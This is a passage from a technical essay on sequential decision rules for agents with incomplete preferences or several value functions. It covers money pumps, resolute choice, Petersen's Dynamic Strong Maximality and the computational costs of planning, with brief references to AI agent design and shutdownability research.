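Yan would reject unexploitability, having argued that an agent can put itself through a money pump without being less rational. Rabinowicz questions the step from exploitation to irrational preferences. He imagines someone who expects to be brainwashed into undue scepticism about some claim. She is right not to adopt that future opinion now, but a persistent bookmaker can use the difference between her present and future opinions to take money from her whatever happens. Her being exploitable therefore doesn't prove that her attitudes are irrational. The agent may not be irrational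 either, but it still loses a point.

A stronger objection targets caution itself. The cautious agent accepts A− because it might later choose badly, but an agent with a fixed way of settling disputed choices could know that it won't. Gustafsson replies that his argument for caution does not depend on what the agent expects. He starts from the claim that trading A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a series, so at least one of the trades must be irrational. By separability, it can't be the second, since the functions disagree about B and A−. The first trade must therefore be irrational, and by future-choice independence it is irrational even if the agent would go on to keep B. In 2016, Gustafsson held that giving up A would have been permissible if the agent had then kept B, but he now thinks it implausible that whether a choice is permissible could depend on later events in this way.

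A fixed rule for settling disputed choices removes the uncertainty but may not prevent the loss. For example, an agent could use ordinary backward induction and either always decline or always accept disputed offers.

| Tree | Always declines | Always accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two projects | (0, 0), dominated | (5, 5) |
| Single-souring pump | A | A |
| Dual-souring pump | A or B | A− or B−, dominated |
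| Precaution Money Pump | A | A−, dominated |

Both agents know what they will do, but each still follows a dominated plan in some of the trees. The agent that always accepts is exploited by the Precaution Money Pump even though it isn't cautious. It would take B− at the fourth offer, so it would accept B at the third. It would then accept A−− at the second, because the value functions disagree about whether A−− or B is better. So at the first offer, it prefers A− to the A−− it would otherwise get.

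The remaining possibility is to reject separability. Elga's comparison of Sally's two situations supports the principle, and Gustafsson thinks that denying it means caring about sunk costs. But an agent that took account of options it had given up could refuse A− because it once had A, and it would no longer need to protect itself from its own later choices. Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, takes account of past options by excluding plans that were dominated earlier.

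### Coordinating with later choices

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to answer Elga without giving up separability, which stops an agent from consulting its past choices but not its future ones. Under Sud's rule, Forward Looking, the agent evaluates whole series of choices from the present onwards. A series is admissible if it is best on at least one of the probabilities in the agent's range. The agent may take only an action that begins an admissible series. If some action would lead to an admissible series whatever permitted choices came later, the agent must take an action with this guarantee.

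In Elga's case, a person who refuses bet A may later refuse bet B, and no probability makes refusing both the best option. If she accepts A, her series of choices is admissible whatever she does about B. She must therefore accept A, and can then accept or refuse B. She never treats B differently because of her choice about A, so Sally's two situations get the same verdict.

The rule has some odd consequences. Someone offered bets A and B must accept whichever comes first. Sud also imagines that the person offered A has a twin who will decide about B for her. She cares only about money, and the possible payoffs are the same, but she may now refuse A because the second choice isn't hers. Similarly, if the landowner hired a separate agent for each project, both agents could decline. Sud replies that judgments of rationality do seem to depend on who is acting, and has no intuition that the person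 with the twin must accept A.

Sud proves that the rule always produces an admissible series when the agent faces a finite number of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition, cares only about money, and knows all the bets in advance. Sud considers the last choice that her probabilities leave open. At some probability in her range, the two options in that choice are equally good. The rule requires every earlier choice to be best at that probability, so the whole series is also best at that probability.

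This also applies to the projects if we count every weighting of v1 and v2 as one of the agent's value functions. Accepting and declining project B are equally good when v1 has a weight of 0.4. If the last of the hundred projects is like B, the agent must accept all 50 projects like A, since each is worth 5 at that weight, and it may accept or decline each project like B. It will then avoid a dominated plan, but it could still end at (−500, 750) by declining every project like B. Which kind it had to accept would depend only on which kind came last.

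Sud then gives a harder puzzle in which foresight no longer helps. A contestant chooses one of three doors, then one of three more, and receives the combined prizes behind the two chosen doors. The prizes depend on whether a proposition is true, and the contestant's probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. With v1 and v2 in place of the two possibilities, the totals are as follows.

| First choice | Then door 4 (4, −4) | Then door 5 (−4, 4) | Then door 6 (2, 2) |
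|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9, 5) | (13, 1) | (5, 9), dominated | (11, 7) |
| Door 2 (5, 10) | (9, 6), dominated | (1, 14) | (7, 12) |
| Door 3 (8, 7) | (12, 3) | (4, 11), dominated | (10, 9) |

At the second choice, door 4 is best on v1, door 5 is best on v2, and door 6 is best when the two count equally. All three are permitted, and after each first door one of them completes a dominated plan. So no first door is safe, and precautionary backward induction doesn't rule any of them out. A contestant who picked at random both times would complete a dominated plan a third of the time. Sud wrote the rule for choices between two options, so it does not strictly apply here, but it can run into the same difficulty with only two, as in the holiday puzzle. Sud credits Seamus Bradley with pointing this out. Sud concludes that Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities survives if it uses a harder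 puzzle than the two bets.

### Sorting plans from the end of the tree

The backward induction described so far chooses one step at a time, but it can also select whole plans. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) studies a method in which the agent starts at the end of the tree and keeps every plan for the remaining choices that its rule permits. The agent then moves back a step, combines the surviving plans and applies the rule again. This avoids comparing every possible plan at once.

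Huntley and Troffaes prove that this works for maximality and E-admissibility, as long as every event in the tree has a positive probability. The plans that survive are exactly those the rule would permit in a single choice among all of them. With the two projects, maximality permits both taking and refusing project B, whether or not the agent took A. At the start of the tree, the agent then compares all four plans, and maximality rules out only doing neither. The default rule fails this test because it discards the option of adding B to A before the agent has compared doing both with doing neither, and doing both is the only plan that both functions rank above doing neither.

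The method also fails for maximin applied to a range of probabilities, where it can leave the agent with a plan worse than one it discarded. It fails too for interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. In one example, X is worth exactly 1 and Y is worth between 2 and 3, so the rule rejects X in a direct choice between them. But an even chance of Y or a third gamble, Z, is worth between 1.5 and 3, and an even chance of X or Z is worth between 1 and 2. Because these ranges overlap, interval dominance permits a plan that includes choosing X, even though it would reject X at the later choice.

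Finding the right plans at the start doesn't ensure that the agent will follow one. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, call a rule subtree perfect if it gives the same answer for part of a decision tree whether the agent considers that part alone or within the whole tree. They use a small tree and two value functions to show how a rule can fail to be subtree perfect. The agent can take an outcome worth (2, 2), or go on to a second choice between (3, −3) and (1, 1).

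| What the agent considers | Permitted outcomes |
|---|---|
| The whole tree | (2, 2) and (3, −3) |
| The second choice alone | (3, −3) and (1, 1) |

In the whole tree, (2, 2) is available and both functions rank it above (1, 1), so maximality and E-admissibility rule out (1, 1). Once the agent has passed up (2, 2), the functions rank the two remaining outcomes differently, and (1, 1) becomes permissible. The example has the same structure as the single-souring pump, with different numbers. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule can be subtree perfect in every tree only if it ranks all the options from best to worst, allowing ties, which excludes any rule that leaves gaps in the ranking.

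Subtree perfectness also doesn't prevent an agent from carrying out a dominated plan through individually permissible choices. Maximality satisfies subtree perfectness when a coin decides which contract the landowner gets. After either result, keeping and exchanging are both permissible, and each is part of some undominated plan for the whole tree. But keeping the contract in both cases is a dominated plan. Huntley and Troffaes give a similar example for E-admissibility, in which every individual choice is permissible but only two of the four plans are.

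Rules for which the backward method works do satisfy a weaker, one-way condition. If a plan is permissible for the whole tree, what remains of it is permissible at every later point the agent reaches. So in the small tree, an agent that passes up (2, 2) to get (3, −3) can carry out its plan at the second choice without violating maximality, but maximality also permits it to take (1, 1) there.

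## Can the agent settle on a whole plan and keep to it?

An agent that looks ahead can find an undominated plan, but maximality may still permit it to abandon that plan halfway through. A natural remedy is for the agent to keep to its plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended as resolute choice. Critics reply that an old plan gives an agent no reason to act against its present preferences. This objection is strongest when the agent prefers to break its plan, but an agent with several value functions rarely does, because a good plan seldom requires it to go against a verdict those functions share.

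### A plan to accept the second bet

Elga considers a planning rule for people with imprecise probabilities, which Tom Dougherty described to him but did not endorse. Whenever such a person acts, she also forms a plan that makes her later actions fit what she has just done, and she follows it unless something unforeseen happens. If she refuses bet A, she plans to accept bet B. If someone offers her only bet B, she has no such plan and may accept or refuse it.

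Elga agrees that this rule is strict and permissive in the right places, but he objects, as he did to Sequence, that Sally's two situations are alike in everything she cares about. The only difference is that refusing B would now break a plan. If breaking plans makes Sally feel guilty, then she cares about something besides money, contrary to the example's assumption. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, Elga finds it mysterious why doing so should count against refusing B, and he considers a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as one against breaking mirrors.

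The comparison with mirrors is incomplete, because someone who breaks mirrors need not end up worse off by her own standards, whereas someone who drops her plans in Elga's example can miss out on a guaranteed $5. This makes it an advantage to be a person who keeps plans, but it may not give her a reason to keep a particular plan once the time comes.

The difficulty arises if, for example, a neighbour may lend the landowner's agent machinery worth 6 points on each of its two value functions. She will lend it only if she expects the agent to help with her harvest afterwards, which would lower its score by 2 points on each function. She correctly predicts nine times out of ten whether the agent would help. An agent that would help has a 90% chance of a net gain of 4, so its expected gain is 3.6 on each function. An agent that wouldn't help has a 10% chance of gaining 6, so its expected gain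 is only 0.6. But once the machinery has arrived, both functions rank going home above helping.

Defenders of resolute choice point to cases like this, in which agents that keep their plans get more of what they want than others do. Elga is convinced by a 1992 objection from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who adapted J. J. C. Smart's charge that some utilitarians engage in "rule worship". Smart was criticizing people who value a rule only for the good it does, yet follow it when breaking it would do more good. Similarly, the agent planned to help with the harvest in order to get the machinery, and it already has the machinery. Laura DeHelian and McClennen replied on behalf of resolute choice in 1993. Defenders of resolute choice are assessing the agent's disposition to help, which leaves it better off overall, while Bratman is assessing the act of helping, which gains the agent nothing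 and loses it 2 points.

### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a plan could bind an agent later, and argues that none of them answers the money-pump arguments. His main example is the Upfront Money Pump, which exploits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with A and is offered trades for A−, then B, then C, and the offers end once it accepts one. It would take C at the third offer, so it would take B at the second, and it therefore takes A− at the first, even though it could have kept A by declining all three.

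On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even though it prefers not to. It would plan to keep A and then turn down C, despite preferring C to A. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so choosing against them is irrational. Citing Bratman, Gustafsson adds that the plan served the agent's ends when the agent adopted it, but no longer does once the agent prefers to deviate. Gustafsson and a reader's comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* both trace the approach to David Gauthier, and the comment adds that McClennen never wrote of choosing against one's preferences.

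On the Revision Approach, which Gustafsson traces to McClennen, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it wants to carry the plan out. Gustafsson replies that if the agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, this suggests that the original preferences were irrational. Adopting the plan would also be an option that the original decision tree did not contain. If we add it, we can attach a penalty large enough to make the agent reject it.

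With several value functions, this approach would discard functions as the agent acts. Elga discusses the equivalent for probabilities. Someone whose probabilities range from 10% to 80% and who refuses bet A would narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, and would then accept bet B. But by the same reasoning, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, and someone who puts on a suede jacket would have to become confident of a dry day, although neither has learned anything about the weather. Similarly, the landowner's agent would come to favour wild land merely because it had turned down some houses.

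Under the Constraint Approach, adopting a plan removes the agent's ability to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can still break it. He also makes the same point about extra options, comparing the constrained agent to Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or free. The first objection is weaker for a machine, since its designer may be able to remove options that a person would always have. The second still applies, because a designer who binds the agent changes the decision problem and may have to give something up to make the change.

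In the last two approaches Gustafsson rejects before turning to preferential gaps, the agent cares about keeping its plans. On the Second-Order Approach, the agent has a separate, higher-level preference for steadfastness. Gustafsson replies that this preference belongs among the agent's overall preferences from the start. The Fine-Grained Approach does include it there, by treating "A, having kept to the plan" and "A, having broken the plan" as different outcomes. Gustafsson then asks why the agent should care about the difference. Its original reasons for the plan may no longer apply. And once the loss is unavoidable, wanting to avoid being a money pump looks to him like caring about sunk costs.

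The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat for two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If the coin favours Abigail, the mother then prefers to give the treat to Abigail. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. An A− that the agent got by breaking a plan doesn't differ in a similar way from any other A−.

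Giving the agent a preference for keeping its plans would also be awkward. Suppose the designer adds a third value function that scores only whether the agent keeps its plans. An agent that has traded A for B would still lack a shared verdict against taking A−, since v2 ranks A− above B. The designer would have to add a penalty for breaking plans to v2 itself, and make it larger than the 9 points by which v2 scores A− above B. v2 would then no longer be the value function that the idealization produced.

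### When no shared verdict opposes the plan

The remaining approach, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, is much less demanding. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. If it applies maximality, it keeps to the plan unless deviating is better according to all its value functions.

This is enough in most of the cases discussed so far. Suppose an agent has adopted an undominated plan, and every value function later ranks some other continuation above the planned one. The agent could have planned that continuation from the start, and every function would have ranked the resulting plan above the adopted one. The adopted plan would then have been dominated, which contradicts the assumption. So an undominated plan never requires the agent to go against a shared verdict, provided the value functions stay fixed and the agent knows where its choices lead.

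The argument also works with a coin toss between the choices. If every function prefers some other continuation to the planned one after heads, switching to it raises the expected value of the whole plan on every function. The neighbour's machinery is an exception because the chance of receiving it depends on what the agent would do afterwards, so changing the plan for the harvest also changes that chance. This is the only one of these examples in which the agent needs the stronger kind of resolve that Bratman criticized.

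Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required agents to follow it. The agent could plan to decline all four offers and keep A, worth (10, 3). At the fourth offer, the functions rank A and B−, worth (1, 9), in opposite orders, so the agent would keep to its plan. It would then have no reason to give up a point at the first offer to protect itself from its later choices. The approach doesn't help in the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent prefers to deviate. However, that pump depends on a cycle of preferences, which shared verdicts never form.

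Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to keep to the plan. At the fourth offer, it knows that it never preferred the plan of keeping A to the plan of ending with B−. It presumably rejected the second plan only because accepting B at the third offer would have been better. B is no longer available, so the agent no longer has that reason to reject B−. Taking B− would make the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but Gustafsson thinks this does not make the present choice irrational.

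He is right that planning to keep A does not make A better than B−. But the functions disagree at the fourth offer, so something other than a shared verdict must settle the choice. A coin toss or the order in which someone lists the options could settle it, but neither is a better basis than an earlier plan, and neither ensures that the agent avoids a dominated plan. The charge of rule worship is also weaker here, because Smart's rule-follower gives up a result that is better by his own standard, whereas an agent that keeps A gives up nothing that both functions rank higher.

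This shows that the agent may always keep its plans, but not that it must. Gustafsson's argument requires only that breaking the plan would be permissible. Under his cautious method, even an agent that reliably keeps its plans would have to pay at the first offer and end with (9, 2), although it would get (10, 3) if it ignored this requirement. That is poor advice for anyone designing an agent, even if Gustafsson is right about what makes preferences rational.

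Gustafsson traces the Conservative Approach to Rabinowicz, who may not have thought it irrational to break such a plan either. According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz mainly stressed that an agent can rationally expect to follow the approach later. A designer can make that expectation correct by building an agent that always follows it.

### Remembering what was available

The Conservative Approach does not help an agent that never adopted a plan, such as a person who refuses bet A without thinking about bet B. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen, a researcher in economic theory, proposes a rule that covers this case too. The article responds to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argued that agents with preferential gaps pursue dominated strategies. The question mattered because the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that let people shut them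 down relies on such gaps.

Petersen's rule builds on strong maximality, under which an agent first eliminates every option that it ranks below another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one it has already eliminated. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z. Maximality permits both X and Z, but strong maximality permits only X, because Z is exactly as good as Y, which the agent ranks below X. This situation cannot arise with shared verdicts, so maximality and strong maximality then permit the same options.

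Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of preferences and indifferences includes a strict preference. Preferences based on unanimous verdicts meet this condition, but those based on the verdict of nearly all the functions may not. In Rabinowicz's example of 100 options and 100 rankings, every option ranks below some other option on 99 of the rankings, so if agreement among 99 were enough, strong maximality would rule out every option.

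Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality or DSM, adapts this to a series of choices. It permits a plan at a given point if the plan meets two conditions:

- The plan is strongly maximal among those still available.
- The agent did not previously have a plan that it ranked higher.

In the single-souring pump, an agent that has traded A for B, worth (15, 0), can keep B or take A−, worth (9, 9). Both options meet the first condition because B is worth more on the first function and A− is worth more on the second. A− fails the second condition because the agent earlier had A, worth (10, 10), which is worth more than A− on both functions. The agent must therefore keep B. At the start, it could choose either A or B.

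DSM also handles the trees that caused trouble for agents that only looked ahead. In the dual-souring pump, the agent may choose A or B first but must then keep its choice. In the Precaution Money Pump, it must decline the first two offers, may accept B at the third, and must keep A if it reaches the fourth. Sud's contestant may open any of the first three doors and then has two permissible doors left, because DSM rules out the door that would complete a dominated plan.

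DSM gives up separability because the agent has to remember what it could have had. If Sally has refused bet A, DSM requires her to accept bet B, but if B is the only bet, she may refuse it. Elga would make the same objection as before. Petersen describes the second condition as a partial way of breaking ties between plans that the agent's preferences leave open, so it never requires the agent to choose against those preferences. This answers the complaint that the rule makes Sally act against her own values, but it does not show that rationality requires her to break the tie this way.

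### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a certain loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a certain loss or misses a certain gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An agent that is both is invulnerable. Since opportunism implies unexploitability, proving that an agent is opportunistic is enough to show that it is invulnerable.

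Proposition 1 concerns an agent that considers one choice at a time and knows the result of each option. If its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it follows strong maximality, no money pump can force it into a loss. To force a loss, a pump would have to offer the agent something it strictly prefers at every step and still leave it with a worse version of what it had at the start. Suzumura consistency rules out the preference cycle this would require. The agent may still end up with A− in the single-souring pump, because nothing compels it to keep B.

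The next two propositions add DSM and a simple kind of planning called naive choice. A naive agent compares all its available plans and starts one that its rule permits, without asking whether it will later change its mind. By Proposition 2, when there are no chance events, a plan is permissible now if and only if the rest of it is permissible at the next step. The agent can therefore reach every undominated outcome and no others, which is the most that any rule excluding all dominated outcomes could permit.

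Proposition 3 extends the result to trees with chance events, under three assumptions:

- The agent values a plan by averaging what it would lead to after each chance event, weighted by probability.
- The agent ranks the remaining plans in the same way before and after each step.
- The probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The second assumption excludes the landowner's agent whose value functions changed when the designer reran the idealization. Petersen also assumes precise probabilities, so the proof does not cover value functions paired with different beliefs, like those of the two groups who wanted the bridge.

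The third assumption fails in the case of the neighbour's machinery. Before the loan, both functions rank the plan to help with the harvest above the plan not to help, by 3.6 to 0.6. After the loan, both rank helping below not helping, so the plan to help is no longer permissible.

Petersen therefore considers backward induction, using Rabinowicz's method of working through the tree once for each way a later choice might go. By Proposition 4, this does not guarantee opportunism if the agent uses strong maximality alone. Petersen argues that this is because backward induction compares options locally, and under strong maximality two options can both be permissible in a small set when only one of them is permissible in a larger set. For example, B and A− are both permissible when they are the only options, but once A is added, A− is no longer permissible, while B still is.

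By Proposition 5, backward induction with DSM reaches an undominated outcome when there are no chance events. Proposition 6 covers trees with chance events and drops the third assumption, so it applies even when someone predicts what the agent will do. Under Proposition 6, the agent's later choices are always consistent with its earlier judgments about which plans it could carry out. However, consistency does not guarantee a good result. The landowner's agent would foresee that it would not help with the harvest, so it could expect only 0.6 from the neighbour's offer, whereas a resolute agent would expect 3.6. Petersen notes that resolute choice makes invulnerability easiest to guarantee, since the agent carries out the plan it first selected.

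Chance events also complicate what the agent has to remember. Suppose a coin toss decides which contract the landowner gets. If the agent waits for the toss and then checks only that its choice belongs to some undominated plan, it may still follow the dominated plan of keeping the contract whichever way the coin lands. To avoid this, the agent has to choose a plan before the toss and remember what it would have done had the coin landed the other way.

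Petersen has since developed the work into a paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which the journal *Theory and Decision* has accepted. Its abstract on PhilPeople, a site for philosophers' work, describes a search for the most permissive such rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

### An undominated result that one function ranks very low

DSM prevents the landowner's agent from declining both projects, since it could have done both. If the agent declines project A, it must accept project B and finish at (15, −10). If it accepts A, it may accept or decline B, finishing at (5, 5) or (−10, 15). None of these outcomes is dominated, but (15, −10) is 10 points worse than doing nothing by v2, and (−10, 15) is 10 points worse by v1.

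The problem is worse with 100 projects, 50 of each kind. Once the agent has declined a project of one kind, DSM requires it to accept every project of the other kind. Suppose the two kinds alternate and the agent tosses a coin whenever DSM leaves it free to choose. It will usually decline a project very early, then accept all 50 projects of the other kind and about half of the kind it declined. It typically scores about −130 on one function and 500 on the other. In more than 99% of attempts, the agent scores lower on one of the functions than it would have by doing nothing.

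The earlier agent, which tossed a coin for every project and ignored what it had already done, almost always followed a dominated plan, but it rarely finished below zero on either function. DSM avoids dominated plans by making the agent favor either v1 or v2, and an early coin toss decides which. Someone who wanted the agent to act only on shared verdicts because the choice between v1 and v2 seemed arbitrary would have little reason to be satisfied with this.

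### The default rule for whole plans

The agent could instead apply the default rule to whole plans, comparing each one with the result of never intervening. As before, it would also need maximality as a second test.

In the two-project case, the plan is to accept project A and then project B. Once the agent has accepted A, v2 ranks stopping higher but v1 ranks going on higher. The functions therefore share no verdict against finishing the plan, and the Conservative Approach is enough for the agent to complete it.

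If there are finitely many plans, this rule never selects a dominated one. If another plan dominates the default, either that plan is undominated or a further plan dominates it, and this chain must end at an undominated plan. Every function ranks that final plan above the default, so the agent may choose it. If nothing dominates the default, the agent stays with it. In both cases, no function ranks the chosen plan below the default.

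The table compares the two rules, assuming that the agent knows the whole tree. In the trading examples, the agent's default is to keep what it has.

| Situation | DSM permits | Default rule for whole plans permits |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with A, single-souring trades | A or B | A |
| Starts with A−, the same trades in reverse | A or B | A |
| Precaution Money Pump | A or B | A |
| Two projects | Project A, project B or both | Both projects |
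| Contract decided by a coin | Any plan except keeping either contract | Exchanging either contract |
| 100 projects | All 50 of one kind and any number of the other | All 50 of one kind and at least 34 of the other |

In the first two rows, an agent following the default rule for whole plans ends with A from either starting point. It could not achieve this by accepting every disputed trade or by refusing every one. With the 100 projects, the agent can still favour one function, but only within limits. Permissible plans range from scoring 250 on both functions to scoring 10 on one and 410 on the other. The neighbour who split the land-use scheme into two clauses would no longer succeed if the agent knew about both clauses when it considered the first.

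With the contracts, the guarantee holds only before the coin lands. If it lands heads, exchanging the contract is one point worse than the default according to v1.

The rule still depends on its default when the agent plans ahead. If project A will run unless the agent intervenes, the agent leaves it running, just as it did when it considered one choice at a time. DSM does not depend on a default, because it compares the available plans with one another and gives none special status.

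The rules also respond differently to mistakes. Suppose the agent declines project A by accident, and project B is still to come. DSM requires it to accept B because it could once have done both projects, and accepting B lowers v2 to −10. Under the default rule for whole plans, the agent declines B because no plan still available scores above (0, 0) on both functions. It then completes a dominated plan, but neither function ends up below its score for doing nothing.

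## What does it cost to evaluate and keep whole plans?

The plan to do both land projects beats doing nothing by 5 points on each value function. That figure assumes the agent finds the plan, starts it and finishes it. But each step is disputed when the agent takes it, something may stop the agent halfway, and the designer may change the value functions before the plan is complete.

### If the second project never happens

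Suppose the agent does project A first, and project B follows with probability q, since the money might run out or the council might refuse a permit. The plan's expected value is then 15q − 10 on v1 and 15 − 10q on v2. The value on v2 is always positive, but the value on v1 is positive only if q is above 2/3. If B is less likely than that, the plan lacks unanimous support, and an agent that applies the default rule to whole plans does nothing.

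Starting with B reverses the two figures.

| Chance that the second project follows | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 80% | (2, 7) | (7, 2) |
| 50% | (−2.5, 10) | (10, −2.5) |

The order of the projects therefore determines which function is exposed to an interruption, and v1 and v2 rank the two orders differently unless B is certain to follow. If the agent tosses a coin to choose the order, the expected value under each function before the toss is 2.5 + 2.5q, which is positive however likely an interruption is. But if q is below 2/3, one function will rank the chosen order below doing nothing after the toss, as happened with the landowner's contracts.

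In general, if a first step lowers a function by L and a later one raises it by G, starting raises the function's expected value only if q is above L/G. For the milder projects worth (−10, 10.5) and (10.5, −10), q must be above 95%. A plan with a small net gain and large individual steps is therefore worth starting only if the agent is almost sure to finish it.

The order matters even more in a long series. Suppose the agent plans to do all 100 projects, but the whole series has some chance of ending after each one. If the two kinds alternate, starting with A, both functions favour the series as long as that chance is below one in three. If all 50 projects like A come first, the chance must be below about 0.8%. The agent can also limit the damage by dividing the work, building a tenth of the homes, then restoring a tenth of the marsh, and so on. An interruption then never leaves either function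 more than 1 point below zero.

### Steps that one function ranks lower

Even if nothing interrupts the agent, it has to take two disputed steps. Starting A lowers v1 by 10, and going on to B lowers v2 by 10. The functions agreed on the plan before it began, but they no longer share a verdict for the agent to act on when it starts B.

The philosophical case against keeping to a plan is weak here, since there is no shared verdict against the second step. The practical drawback is that the agent loses a guarantee that may have been the reason for adopting the default rule, namely that no single action would be worse than inaction on any of the functions. The remaining guarantee covers only the plan as a whole, based on the information available at the start.

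Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, thinks it unrealistic to expect unlimited cooperation from a person's later selves in carrying out an undominated plan. He therefore supposes that each self will accept a plan that falls short of the best one it could enforce by at most a fixed amount. The search for a plan can then fail, because every undominated plan examined may exceed this limit for some later self.

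Each of Jaffray's selves ranks plans in a single way, but we can apply the same limit to v2 at the second step. A limit of 9 points would block project B, although finishing both projects scores higher on both functions than doing neither. The agent would then be left at (−10, 15), unless it had foreseen the problem and declined A as well. The agent therefore has to plan from the start around any limit on how far a function may fall at one step.

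### Remembering what is no longer available

Under DSM, which excludes plans that were dominated earlier, an agent may decline project B if B is the only project offered, but not if it has already declined project A. A tester who offered only B and saw the agent decline it would therefore wrongly predict that the agent would also decline B after declining A.

Engineers who design agents with several objectives have found similar effects. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes an agent whose best choice depends on what it has already earned. The agent tries to make the lower of its two totals as high as possible, and it can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because adding (4, 4) would leave its lower total at 4.

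The survey also gives an example, adapted from D. J. White, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If it must make the same choice every time, none of the three policies is dominated. But alternating between the first two is better on both objectives than always taking (1, 1), provided a one-step delay reduces a reward's value by less than half. To alternate, the agent has to know what it did last time, or at least which step it is on.

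Anyone checking such an agent needs a record of what it could have done as well as what it did. This record can sometimes be short. With the 100 projects, DSM requires the agent to remember only whether it has declined a project and, if so, which kind. The default rule for whole plans needs a running count of each kind. In a less regular series, the agent might have to keep the value of every plan it has passed up. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes that, under rules that measure regret against the best alternative, the choice can depend on whether options already given up still count as alternatives.

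The record can also be wrong or missing. If someone convinces an agent that it once declined project A, DSM will require it to accept project B and finish at (15, −10), even if A was never on offer. If the agent loses its record after trading A for B in the single-souring pump, it may then take A−. The same could happen if one agent hands a task to another without the record.

Testers can still rely on the value functions themselves. *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities*, also by Jaffray, proposes that a person's preferences should ignore the rest of the decision tree even though their behaviour does not. Similarly, a tester could confirm that v1 and v2 rank outcomes as expected, whatever happened earlier, and then use the record to work out what the agent should do.

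### More than two billion plans

Five yes-or-no choices in a row, with no chance events, allow only 32 plans. If a chance event with two possible results comes between each choice and the next, a plan has to cover one situation at the first choice, two at the second, then four, eight and sixteen. That makes 31 situations with two options each, which allow 2³¹ plans, or more than two billion. A sixth choice would raise the number to 2⁶³, about nine quintillion.

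An agent with one value function can work backwards through the tree's 341 choice nodes, keeping the better option at each, so it never has to list whole plans. An agent with several functions may have to keep both options whenever the functions disagree.

Working backwards still gives the right plans for maximality and E-admissibility, and it can save work. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, a company decides whether to test a site for oil and whether to drill. It would have to compare ten whole plans at once, but never more than three if it works backwards. It can save more effort by using interval dominance, which takes less computation, to discard plans as it works backwards. Interval dominance gives wrong answers on its own, but applying maximality to the remaining plans gives the right ones.

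The saving depends on discarding plans early, so it is smallest when most choices are disputed. In the landowner's two-project case there is no saving, because all four plans remain until the last comparison.

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, measured how much work it takes to evaluate and keep whole plans, using a problem in which a farmer tests a pig for disease each month and decides whether to treat it. They gave the farmer a range for the probability that the pig was ill at the start. In one version, the farmer remembers every test and treatment, so there are 32 possible histories at the third decision. In the other, the farmer knows only the latest test result.

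| Initial chance of illness | Rule | Full memory | Latest test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | Maximality | 18 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10% to 20% | E-admissibility | 24 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0% to 50% | Maximality | Did not finish | 4 seconds |
| 0% to 50% | E-admissibility | 585 seconds | 4 seconds |

The pattern matters more than the running times, since computers are faster now. Wider disagreement and longer memory each made the problem harder, and with both, the computation using maximality did not finish. E-admissibility needs a more complicated test, but the computation using it finished because it discarded more plans along the way. In the worst case, where a rule discards nothing, working backwards leaves as many plans to compare as listing them all at the start.

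Forgetting earlier states can also make the calculation wrong. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, studied a standard backward method that White published in 1982 for problems with several objectives. In a problem with 64 plans that depend only on the current state, a full search found six undominated results, but White's method gave thirteen. An agent that doesn't remember earlier states can't achieve the other seven. Mifrani proves that the method is correct if plans may depend on earlier states, if there are no chance events, or if the problem has at most three time steps.

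### Shorter lists

Many plans lead to the same result, so an agent can save space by storing values instead of plans. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to accept or decline the 100 land projects, but only 2,601 different results, of which 101 are undominated. If the agent works backwards, it never has to keep more than 101 pairs of values. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses this idea for agents that don't know which of several environments they are in. The space needed to write out a single plan can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but the list of its expected pay-offs needs only polynomial space.

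This works well for the land projects because there are only two kinds. If 20 projects were worth (1, −1), (2, −2), (4, −4) and so on, doubling each time, all 1,048,576 combinations would be undominated. Such cases may be rare. According to *Parameterized Algorithms for Computing Pareto Sets* (2025), the set of undominated results is commonly not too large for real-world inputs, and for many problems, small random changes to the numbers provably keep its expected size manageable.

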